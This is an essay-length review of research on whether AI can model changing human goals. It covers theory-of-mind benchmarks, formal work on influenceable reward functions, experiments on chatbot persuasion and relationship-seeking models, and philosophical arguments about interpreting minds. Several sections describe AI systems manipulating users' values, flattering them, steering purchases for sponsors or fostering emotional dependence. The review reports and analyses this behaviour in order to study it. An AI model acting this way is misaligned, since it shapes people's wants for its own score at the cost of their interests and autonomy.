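Users in these studies announce their changes, often with a phrase such as "Wait, I need to correct that". People's goals also change without announcement, because of something that happens to them. *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynToM, a test of whether language models can follow such changes in a story. Each of its 1,100 stories has five connected scenes. GPT-4-Turbo planned how a character's beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions would develop and what would trigger each change, then wrote the dialogue. Human annotators discarded the stories they found implausible. In one example, John goes from feeling inferior to feeling respected because Beverly praises his expertise.

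People answered 77.7% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4o, the best of ten models, answered 64.0%. GPT-4o did better than people on questions about what a character intended in a single scene (87.5% versus 79.0%), but much worse on questions about how those intentions changed between scenes (51.9% versus 73.8%).

Part of this gap exists because language models often lose information from the middle of a long text, even when the text has nothing to do with minds. In stories with seven scenes, GPT-4o correctly answered only 26% of the questions about the change between the third and fourth scenes. When the researchers cut everything after the fourth scene, its score rose to 47%.

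Newer models do much better overall than GPT-4o. Wang and Tong (2026), in *Beyond Large Language Models*, gave 1,420 of the DynToM questions to Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash. It scored 84.35%, higher than the human average from 2025, although people answered a different selection of questions. But Gemini scored only 43.75% on questions about why a mental state had changed. This is the same weakness as that of the planner that registers a switch of goals but cannot explain it.

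Wang and Tong compared it with a system of their own, which scored 96.48% overall and 97.50% on the questions about why. For each event, their system constructs up to three interpretations from the character's point of view and rates 40 mental factors under each. It then combines the result with what the character felt before:

new state = (1 − λ) × response to this event + λ × earlier states

The weight λ is never more than 0.5, so the past never counts for more than the present. The designers set this limit by hand, like the corridor planner's 20%, and both numbers affect how quickly a system adapts.

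Wang and Tong also wrote pairs of stories that were identical except for one early detail, which should have made the character react differently to later events. Gemini distinguished the two versions, though less clearly than human annotators did. GPT-6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash eventually gave similar predictions for both.

These results favour the working-model view's claim that explicit causes help, but they come from only 20 DynToM stories and from tests that Wang and Tong wrote themselves. Their system also uses a language model to interpret the events and rate the factors. The language model could apparently supply the parts of a good explanation when a program specified which ones were needed. Similarly, the models in the study by You and colleagues could record who saw what but often failed to combine that information.

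*Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) addresses a related problem. Most existing world models, which are systems that simulate how a situation will develop, simulate only physical things. In one example, Alice has hidden a present in the closet, and Bob is searching the living room. A simulation that tracks only objects can represent where the present is, but not that Alice wants to keep it a surprise and so may send Bob to the kitchen.

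Their method has a language model write down the physical scene and what each person believes, wants and feels. The model then works out what the main character can perceive, simulates how each of six possible actions would change the scene and people's minds, and scores the results. Fei and Zhao tested it on 448 scenes with eight language models. The models chose the character's most likely next action 63.3% of the time when they answered directly and 77.9% when they reasoned six times and took a vote. They scored 87.9% with the full method and 75.8% without the information about minds. People scored 98.5%.

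To find out where the remaining errors came from, the researchers replaced the output of one stage at a time with the correct version. Correct predictions of how the scene and the minds would change helped most, adding 3.5 percentage points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score. A correct description of the starting situation added 2.8. Fei and Zhao conclude that simulating change is the main bottleneck. But these gains differ by only about three scenes, so it would be safer to say that both stages cause errors. The test also looks only one action ahead. It can show whether a model predicts that Bob will now search the kitchen, but not whether the model could follow the change if Bob gave up and decided that he did not care about presents.

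### Revising a request and changing what one wants

A man asks an assistant to book a steakhouse for Friday and then writes, "Actually, make it vegetarian." The assistant should change the booking whatever his reason, but what it should conclude about him depends on that reason. If he has been vegetarian for years and picked the steakhouse by mistake, it should reconsider what it inferred from his earlier requests. If he gave up meat this week, those inferences were correct at the time but are now out of date. If he just learned that his guest doesn't eat meat, his own tastes haven't changed.

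*Human-Oriented World Model* draws part of this distinction. When a person corrects a fact, a system should reconsider the evidence it relied on. When a person adopts a new goal, the system should act on it from then on, without treating their earlier statement of what they wanted as wrong. The paper, which reports no experiments, also separates changes in a person from changes in their circumstances, and warns that the available evidence may not show which has happened.

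The tests with evolving requests measure how well a system handles a revised request. They score only the final answer, which corresponds to Friday's booking, and the right booking is the same whatever the man's reason. In many of the tasks, nobody's goal changes. A typical revision in the mathematics problems replaces a wrong number with the right one. A user who moves from finding a restaurant to booking a table has switched tasks, but both tasks serve the goal of eating there. A system could therefore get full marks without representing the reasons behind a request.

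DynToM comes closer to measuring changes in what people want, because its characters form new intentions in response to events and some questions are about what caused the change. However, it is a static test, and a language model planned the changes, so they may be tidier than real ones. A real person might leave a conversation with a different intention without being able to say which remark changed it.

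A second request could show whether a system had understood the first change. In separate trials, an experimenter could give the assistant each of the three reasons for the vegetarian booking, then have the man ask a month later for a table for one at "somewhere I'd like". The assistant should choose the steakhouse only if he had changed the earlier booking for his guest. In a harder version, the experimenter would leave out the reason and check whether the assistant asked for it.

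Such an experiment would still treat the man's wishes as something the assistant only has to discover. The studies of changing requests do the same. Tack et al. and Zhang et al. fixed the user's final request before each conversation began, so the model could not influence what the user ended up wanting.

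## What follows when the AI itself changes a person's goals

An assistant that someone talks to every day may change that person's goals while learning what they are. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. If its developers trained it to maximise her later satisfaction, it may do better by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she made the request.

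An assistance game holds Alice's reward function fixed, so it cannot represent an AI changing her goals. Once her values can change, an assistant that knows exactly what she wants at every moment still has to decide whether to serve her earlier or later values.

### A model in which values can change

Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a machine that acts over time. It has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a single reward function. They replace the single reward function with a family of them:

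M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of situations and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of evaluative states the person could be in. An evaluative state θ includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state θ gives to action a when it changes the situation from s to s′. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in situation s when the person is in state θ, leads to situation s′ and leaves the person in state θ′.

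The AI's action can change the person as well as the world, and different versions of the person can give the same event different scores. In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next step, which can be thought of as the next day. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
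|---|---|---|
| Score by Bob's natural values | −100 | +10 |
| Score by Bob's altered values | +100 | −100 |

With his natural values, Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, but with his altered values he wants the system always to show it, even if he stopped being one.

Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction, scoring each day's action by the values he holds that day. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 on the first day and, once they have changed his values, 100 on every later day. Doing nothing scores 10 a day. Over two days, showing him the theories totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20. Over three days the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten days they are 800 and 100. A system that plans at least three days ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though ten days of conspiracy theories score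 −1,000 by his natural values.

Nobody has to program the system to manipulate him, because his values affect its score. Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for cases where one action permanently changes a person's values. A system that maximises the satisfaction a person feels at the time will make the change if it plans far enough ahead and the person's average satisfaction afterwards would be clearly higher than the best average possible without the change.

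Bob's reported scores can't settle whether he is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Concluding that he is because he gains 100 a day assumes that a point means the same to both versions of him. In practice the scores would come from Bob's own judgements, and if he knew how the system used them, he could change his −100 to −10,000 to protect himself. His altered self could then raise the +100 in response, and so on without end. There may still be some other way to compare the two lives.

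### Eight possible objectives

One remedy is to judge everything by the values Bob started with, which would lead the system to leave the natural Bob alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his values, it would keep feeding him conspiracy theories and convert him again if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They suggest that a therapy chatbot could do the same to a patient who starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought but would otherwise have come to question them. Updating the system's record of Bob's values might not help, since a locked-in Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

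Judging by a person's initial values can also lead a system to change those values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps pushing because his earlier self wanted it to.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose values score the AI's actions.

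| Objective | Values that score each action | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's values at that moment | Favours altering Bob if the system plans three days ahead |
| Final | The person's values at the end | Favours altering Bob even if the system plans one day ahead |
| Initial | The person's values at the start | Locks in bad values, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts | The values the person would have had without the AI | Cannot aim to improve on those values, and still pushes Derek |
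| Constrained real-time | Values at that moment, which must develop exactly as they would without the AI | Rules out teaching or therapy that changes values |
| Myopic | Present values, looking only one step ahead | Favours clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One set of values that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still move the person away from it |
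| Unambiguous improvement | Every set of values the person could come to have | Often allows only doing nothing |

The final objective is the most permissive towards manipulation, because the system can gain by changing the person who judges it into someone who approves of what it did. If the system acts only once, altering Bob scores 100 by the altered Bob's judgment, while leaving him alone scores 10.

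The myopic objective protects the natural Bob because it doesn't count the later gain from changing his goals. But clickbait gets clicks immediately and erodes the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system will use it and a more far-sighted one may not. No single planning horizon is safe in both cases. YouTube experimented with longer planning partly because of clickbait.

The last objective is Carroll and colleagues' own, and they call it ParetoUD. It allows a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, only if no version of the person expects it to be worse than inaction:

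expected score of π by R_θ ≥ expected score of inaction by R_θ, for every θ in Θ

The system must then choose a passing policy that it could not improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. The rule would allow influence that every version welcomes. It protects the natural Bob, because he objects to the conspiracy theories. But the rule also gives every version a veto, including versions with bad reasons for objecting.

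### The same numbers in a different story

Suppose Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. While she is tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone +10. Once she is energised, she rates being nudged +100 and being left alone −100. She applies these new ratings even to times when she is tired, though she knows she won't want to be nudged then.

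These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the same actions lead to the same changes of state. Yet many people who object to what happens to Bob would think that the trainer should, or at least may, nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues point out that any rule based only on this mathematical structure has to treat the two cases alike, so a rule that protects Bob from conspiracy theories also prevents the trainer from nudging Diana.

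This is hard to explain on the working-model view. A system with a good causal model could predict every change in Bob and Diana perfectly, and work out what each would want if the system acted differently, but it would not represent whether either had reason to welcome the change.

A defender of the working-model view can reply that whether a change of goals is legitimate is a moral question. A historian may understand exactly how propaganda turned a village against its neighbours without having a theory of which changes of mind are legitimate. If she wrongly approved of the propaganda, she would be mistaken about morality, not about the villagers. Understanding people's goals is also separate from caring about them, so it would be odd to require good moral judgement for understanding.

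This reply is partly right, but the table of scores leaves out facts about Bob and Diana as well as moral judgments. Bob presumably came to want conspiracy theories because he believed false things, while Diana came to want nudges because exercise gave her energy. Bob might stop wanting the stories if he learned that somebody had invented them, but no similar discovery seems likely to put Diana off exercise. A causal model of a mind should include these facts, so a system that had only the scores would not understand Bob well, whatever its moral views. Carroll and colleagues accept that one could call their description incomplete, but they doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information in practice.

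Adding these facts would not remove every disagreement. Two people could know everything about Diana and still have a moral disagreement about whether a trainer should disturb someone who wants to be left alone. A system could understand her as well as either of them does without taking a side.

### Evidence that AI systems change what people want

Early work on this problem relied largely on argument and simulation. In 2022, Carroll and three colleagues simulated the users of a recommender system to learn how their preferences would change. The concern was that a system rewarded for satisfying people's future preferences would make those preferences easier to satisfy. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time is similar to rewarding it for satisfying users' preferences at each moment, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

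The usual way of training language models on people's approval is closer to the final objective. A person reads two finished answers and picks the one they think is better, so an answer that wins them over by flattering them or hiding information may beat a more honest one. Carroll and colleagues consider chatbots' tendency to flatter users consistent with this incentive. Flattery alone does not show that a chatbot has changed what anyone wants, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested for such changes more directly.

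A chatbot can change which product people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose one to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. When a chatbot put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, not a significant difference. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, the figure was 61.2%. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label added, it was 55.5%, again not a significant difference.

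Because books were sponsored at random, their quality cannot explain the extra choices. The effect was similar for all five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. But many readers probably had no particular book in mind beforehand, so the chatbot may have shaped new preferences more often than it changed existing ones. It may also have needed little insight into the readers, since o3 persuaded people without choosing facts to fit their beliefs and values.

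Chatbots can also influence people when nobody has asked them to persuade. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, such as whether a man should take a better-paid job in another city when his partner likes the city they live in. After writing advice on each one, participants rated how much they resembled people with various values. For the second dilemma, 150 of them first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, instructed to help them think without recommending an action or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

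Rahman and colleagues compared how much weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, and to social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. People who had talked to a chatbot moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), relative to people who had read a summary. By the third dilemma, which everyone faced without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

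A temporary shift could still matter if someone made a lasting decision during it. The researchers did not score which side people's advice favoured, so it is unclear whether the shift affected that advice. The study compared AI conversation with reading, not with human conversation, so a talk with a friend might have had the same effect.

Changes over a month are harder to dismiss as a passing mood. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose to talk to a human.

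| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Familiarity with ChatGPT does not explain the change, because people who discussed non-personal topics grew just as familiar with it. But participants said whom they would choose, and Shi and colleagues did not track whom they actually turned to. The analysis also left out more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because they missed daily conversations or surveys.

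It is also unclear whether people's underlying desires changed. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues found that five minutes of talking to an AI about an emotional experience raised people's opinion of how supportive it could be. Afterwards, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of people who had talked to a stranger. Someone who wants support and discovers a good source of it has learned where to get it, but may still want the same thing as before.

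*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern that is harder to explain as learning. The researchers steered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B to make versions that sought a relationship with the user, for example by claiming feelings and experiences, and versions that avoided one. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

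In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Yet after the four weeks, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions were 5.83 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and their emotional and social health was no better.

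In the four-week trial, 23.0% of people across all versions of the AI came to want it more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended. They estimate that one more person followed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

These results make the choice between objectives important in practice. Developers usually train language models on ratings of brief exchanges, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings overstate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. The results also make goals harder to infer. If someone returned to a system every evening, it would probably infer that she increasingly valued the conversations, even though she might be enjoying them less.

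In September 2025, *PRISM-X* (2026) showed people what they had written in 2023 about how they wanted AI to behave. 92.0% agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences, although the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. People may be inclined to agree with their own words, and broad statements are easy to keep agreeing with. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that regular use quickly changes everything people want from AI.

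### Constructive Alignment

In Constructive Alignment, Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose limits on how they may do so. Their model resembles the one that produced the Bob example, but it separates beliefs from preferences:

(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P(· | x, θ, b, a, m)

Here x is the situation, θ the person's preferences, b their beliefs, a the AI's action, and m the design of the interaction, which people choose and which includes how the system presents options. Together these determine the probabilities of the next situation, preferences and beliefs. Preferences come in four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values. The system tries to improve its estimate of the person's wellbeing while obeying five constraints. Kanwal and Tran report no experiments, but the cases of Alice, Bob and Diana are a reasonable first test.

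One constraint, reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied the person may be when they look back on what happened:

D(whole course of events; final preferences) ≤ ε

Bob ends up a contented conspiracy theorist, so manipulating him easily passes the final objective's test, which shows the weakness of that objective again. A better check would be to tell people what was done to them and then ask whether they approve. Salvi and colleagues did something similar. They offered readers a dollar in place of the book they had chosen, and between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the group. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. In the groups that a chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. Most of those who kept their book presumably liked the look of it and had no reason to give it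 up. Their approval is evidence that the choice did them little harm, but it does not show that the persuasion was acceptable.

Another constraint, bounded influence, compares the person's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, and limits the total difference over time:

Σ distance(expected preferences with the AI, expected preferences under the baseline) ≤ B

If the baseline is the AI doing nothing and the distance between the two states counts as 1, each day that Bob spends as a conspiracy theorist uses one unit of the budget B, and so does each day that Diana spends energised. The limit therefore restricts both equally. Kanwal and Tran allow designers to choose another baseline, such as a human tutor for educational software. A human trainer would be a natural baseline for Diana, and the nudges might then use almost none of the budget, but by choosing that baseline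 the designers would have decided in advance which influence was acceptable.

Kanwal and Tran also add a limit meant to control how fast preferences change. As written, it caps the distance from the baseline at each moment, so it would allow a sudden jump within the cap and forbid a slow drift beyond it. Limiting the change from one moment to the next would fix this.

Epistemic integrity works better for the cases of Bob and Diana. It requires that there be no increase in the expected error of any factual belief that shapes a person's preferences. This rule can distinguish two cases with the same scores, because conspiracy theories break it and encouragement to exercise need not. It can do this only because the model represents beliefs separately.

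The rule works only if someone can decide what counts as an error, which is not always possible. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking versions also made people more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious, and there is no agreed way to judge whether that belief is correct. The rule also misses influence that involves no factual mistake. The people who talked through a dilemma with a chatbot may have come to give ambition more weight without believing anything false.

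The constraint of inner coherence limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. Alice begins with such a conflict because she craves fast food but wants to be healthy. An assistant could resolve it by helping her enjoy healthier meals or by persuading her to stop caring about her health. Either would make her preferences coherent, and she might endorse the change afterwards. Epistemic integrity would rule out falsely reassuring her about her diet, but not constantly telling her how good the burgers taste. A tight limit on influence might prevent that, but it could also prevent an assistant from helping a smoker lose the desire to smoke. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of doing nothing is not enough in cases such as addiction, where leaving someone alone may do harm.

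The remaining constraint, empowerment under uncertainty, requires the system to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want. If Alice asked for a burger, an assistant might remind her of her earlier request and ask whether she had changed her mind. This seems sensible, though the wording of the question could affect her answer. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for the constraint.

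Constructive Alignment presents its five constraints as one possible set, and leaves open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. Each constraint also requires the system to estimate preferences that nobody can observe directly, so the problem of the perverse planner applies here too. Constructive Alignment is therefore closer to a list of things to measure than to a method that a developer could use today.

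Researchers could measure one of these things by extending the book experiment. Before revealing the sponsorship, they could ask an AI system to predict which readers would give up their book after learning of it. A system with information only about how much each reader liked the book would have little basis for telling them apart. If it also had information about why they liked it, it might predict that a reader drawn by the plot would keep the book and that a reader who had trusted the chatbot to be impartial would take the dollar.

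## Whether an AI must model people in terms people would recognise

A system that predicts which readers will give up their book might represent one reader as enjoying the plot and another as trusting the chatbot, and both would recognise themselves in those descriptions. Another system might predict just as well using thousands of internal quantities, none of which corresponds to a belief, a desire or anything else people have a word for.

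There are several arguments that the second system could not understand the readers. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that one can interpret a mind only by finding it largely rational and largely right about the world. Simulation theory implies that an interpreter uses its own mind as the model, which works less well if the two minds differ. Thomas Nagel's argument about bats suggests that an interpreter that has never had the same kind of experience will miss something, however much it knows. A machine could meet Davidson's condition but not Nagel's, so the arguments need separate answers.

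### Finding people mostly right

Davidson asked how someone could learn to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that the interpreter cannot tell what the speaker's words mean without knowing what she believes, and vice versa. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that her beliefs are consistent and, judged by his own, mostly true. If she keeps making the same sound when a rabbit is in view, he supposes that the sound is about rabbits. He tests this against other things she says, and adjusts both his translations and the beliefs he attributes to her until they fit.

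Any single guess may be wrong, but Davidson thought that all interpretation requires the principle. For example, if a user asks an assistant to book a table for Tuesday the 14th, and the 14th is a Wednesday, the assistant can identify the mistake only by assuming that the user is right about nearly everything else, such as what a restaurant is and which month it is.

The principle of charity, applied crudely, gives the wrong answer about Ayesha, who went to the wrong screen for her chocolate. An interpreter who gave her as many true beliefs as possible would assume that she knew where it was. Some philosophers prefer a principle of humanity, which Lander University describes as an attempt to maximise intelligibility instead of truth. Ayesha's mistake is intelligible if she never saw where the chocolate went.

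Neither principle requires a human interpreter. The inverse planner already assumes that people know where the walls are and take sensible routes, which is charity on the scale of a maze. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that a similar assumption lets an observer infer wants that a person has never displayed. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because a scorpion would threaten his health. In his formula, the value of an outcome o is what it is worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other things the person values:

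V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the worth of o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of a further outcome x. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and believes a vaccination would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected value is −10 without the vaccination and −4 with it, so the impact is 6. If a sore arm counts as −1, vaccination is worth 5 to her. If she learned she was already immune, the impact would fall to 0 and vaccination would be worth −1, so she should stop wanting it. We could not work this out from a ranking of outcomes, which records only that she prefers to be vaccinated.

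Davidson's condition therefore favours models with a recognisable structure, in which beliefs and wants support one another, but machines can meet it without much difficulty.

### Using one's own mind as the model

Simulation theory sets a harder condition, because the machine's own thinking would need to resemble that of the person it models. Cuzzolin recommends that a machine with no evidence about someone start by simulating them with its own thinking, as children seem to do. But a machine that never tired of comparing options might expect a shopper to read all forty labels on a shelf.

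Some evidence suggests that a similar mismatch affects language models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares base models, which have only learned to continue text, with the assistants and reasoning models that developers made from them. It tests them on nearly 26 million responses that 208,021 people gave in psychological experiments. The base models predicted people's responses better in almost every comparison. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the difference grew from an effect size of 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, which is still small. The difference was largest for experiments on reasoning and language. The researchers suggest that people reason with shortcuts and biases, which a model picks up from text and then loses when developers train it to give correct answers.

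We would expect this if an assistant predicted people partly by working out what it would answer itself. It is not proof, because the extra training may just have made the models worse at continuing a transcript as a human would. Either way, the text-only models count against the idea that an interpreter must resemble the people it interprets, since they have no body or daily life and learned to predict people from what people wrote.

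Defenders of simulation can reply that these models have acquired something like a human mind to simulate with. That may be true, but it would mean that an interpreter can learn the mind it simulates with. People also learn to interpret minds unlike their own. A commenter on *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, a blog post by Stuart Armstrong, points out that traders have long dealt with distant civilisations whose people thought very differently, and that people can read animals once they learn the signs. Simulation theory shows that a mind unlike the one it is interpreting must get its first guesses from somewhere other than itself.

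### Sharing the experience

In his 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel argued that some facts about a mind can be grasped only from a point of view like its own. Bats find their way by making high-pitched calls and listening for the echoes. A person can imagine hanging upside down and catching insects in her mouth, but this tells her only what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does. Learning more about the bat's brain would not tell her what it is like for the bat. Nagel added that intelligent bats or Martians might be equally unable to conceive of human experience, and would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing it is like to be human.

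The best reply is that Nagel's argument is about experience, and an observer can often understand a goal without knowing what the experience is like. A biologist who has no idea what echolocation feels like can know that a bat is chasing a moth. If she also knows that some moths make clicks that disrupt echolocation, she can explain why the bat missed and infer that it would have caught a silent moth.

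The reply is weaker for goals that are about experience, as many human goals ultimately are. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises to keep his health, and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason why he hates pain. A machine's causal model could put pain at the end of this chain, along with its causes and what people will give up to avoid it. The machine might then correctly predict that a woman with migraines would accept a drug that makes her drowsy, but it would still not know what a migraine is like.

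A doctor who has never had a migraine may know better than a fellow sufferer which treatment a patient would choose, and the patient's own reports can supply much of what the doctor lacks. Many sufferers would still say that a machine that has never had a migraine doesn't really understand what they want. If the missing knowledge makes no difference to what the patient would choose, give up or later regret, then the doctor fully understands her goal and lacks only knowledge of her experience. If it does make a difference, researchers can test whether the machine gets that right.

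### Armstrong's argument

Charity also leaves a problem, which Armstrong has stressed. It rules out the perverse planner, who always does the opposite of what she wants, because that interpretation makes her irrational in everything she does. But the most charitable interpretation of anyone is that they are perfectly rational. By that standard, the man who stays up until one every night watching videos wants to do exactly that, and he talks about going to bed early only because he likes saying it.

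Armstrong's paper with Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone does not determine preferences. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) concludes that a person's preferences are an interpretation that an observer adopts for some purpose, rather than a fact about the world. Dennett's intentional stance is for predicting people, whereas Armstrong's "preference stance" is for finding out what they want in order to satisfy it. People find it easy to do both at once because evolution gave them what he calls empathy machinery. This machinery is roughly the same in everyone, so people usually agree about what an angry man wants, and their agreement makes his motive look like a plain fact. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that predicts human behaviour perfectly and concludes that people are fully rational, and he writes that it "would not be wrong".

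The mental machinery people use to interpret one another's motives also makes them see motives in the weather and the stock market. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong takes these errors as evidence that this machinery is a product of human evolution and not of pure logic. He expects that if people met aliens, each side would interpret the other's motives in ways the other found incorrect, no matter how much information they had.

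### Ten labelled examples

In another exchange under the same post, a commenter challenges this by imagining a new job at a factory, where Alice sometimes hits the Big Machine and says that it is "flooping". Nobody defines the word, but a new worker learns that a flooping machine usually makes a certain noise and usually has a loose belt. The commenter thinks that aliens could learn about motivation in the same way. They would need plenty of unlabelled information about people and ten clear examples, such as someone in a normal state of mind who says "I want to do X", and would look for what the examples had in common. This assumes that the aliens sort the world into categories roughly as people do, but not that they have human motives. Armstrong answered that a doorknob exists in the world, whereas a motive is an observer's interpretation of an agent.

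That difference matters less than he suggests. Rudeness is also a matter of interpretation, and foreigners learn to recognise it. The problem is that all ten examples are clear cases, in which what a woman says she wants is also what she does and what she is glad of afterwards, so the aliens could attach the word "motivation" to any of these. The man with the videos says one thing and does another. The aliens would conclude that he wants to sleep if they had attached the word to what people say, or that he wants to watch if they had attached it to what people do. As Armstrong says, more footage of him would not help them choose. More labelled examples would help if they included people like him, though the labels would sometimes conflict because people disagree about such cases too.

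Novels, advice columns and court reports describe people who act against their stated wishes, and record how others interpreted their actions and why. A system trained to continue this text has to learn when people call an action a slip, a temptation or a change of mind. It can thereby acquire the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say nobody can deduce from observation alone. Writing is also behaviour, so perverse planners could have produced all of it. The system doesn't have to rule that out, because it only has to apply the word "want" as people do. People would say that a woman who walks to A, asks the way to A and smiles when she arrives wanted to go there.

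This answers Armstrong's practical worry more than it refutes his argument. He accepts that the human way of interpreting people could help an AI if "we manage to get our empathy machine into" it, and text is one way to do that. But text also includes people's mistakes. Armstrong notes that people tend to see rival groups as united and deliberately evil, and much writing describes them that way.

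Text also gives little guidance on cases that people have never had to decide how to describe. Armstrong later worked on this problem under the name "concept extrapolation". The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of a system that can recognise hot dogs and encounters a new combination of sausage and bread. An AI that can change people's goals will raise similar questions about what people want. If an assistant has soothed away Alice's worries about her health, people may disagree about whether she now wants the burger.

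### Centaur

A system that applies the word "want" correctly might still predict people by some other means. De Font-Reaulx accepts that purely statistical methods let Spotify predict which unfamiliar bands someone will like, but he expects them to fail when there are few similar cases to learn from. The most ambitious test of such methods so far is Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices without any stated psychological theory.

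Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made Centaur by training Llama-3.1-70B on written records of 160 psychological experiments. The records contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each record gives the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. The researchers trained Centaur to predict only the choices. They left a tenth of the participants out of training for testing, and compared Centaur with models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments.

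Each prediction's score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Centaur's average score was 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of exp(−0.44), or 64%. The table converts the other scores the same way.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
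| Familiar task, with magic carpets in place of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Gambling task with an unfamiliar number of options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than the psychologists' models did in all but one of the familiar experiments. The psychologists' models describe people in fairly recognisable terms, such as how much they value a reward or how fast they learn. Predicting behaviour in familiar experiments evidently does not require a theory stated in such terms.

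### Whether Centaur uses the task

Critics suspect that Centaur relies on habits in how people answer. Someone who has pressed the same key five times may well press it again, whatever the experiment is about. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that in some tasks Centaur could beat the psychologists' models even without a description of the task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when it was not given earlier choices.

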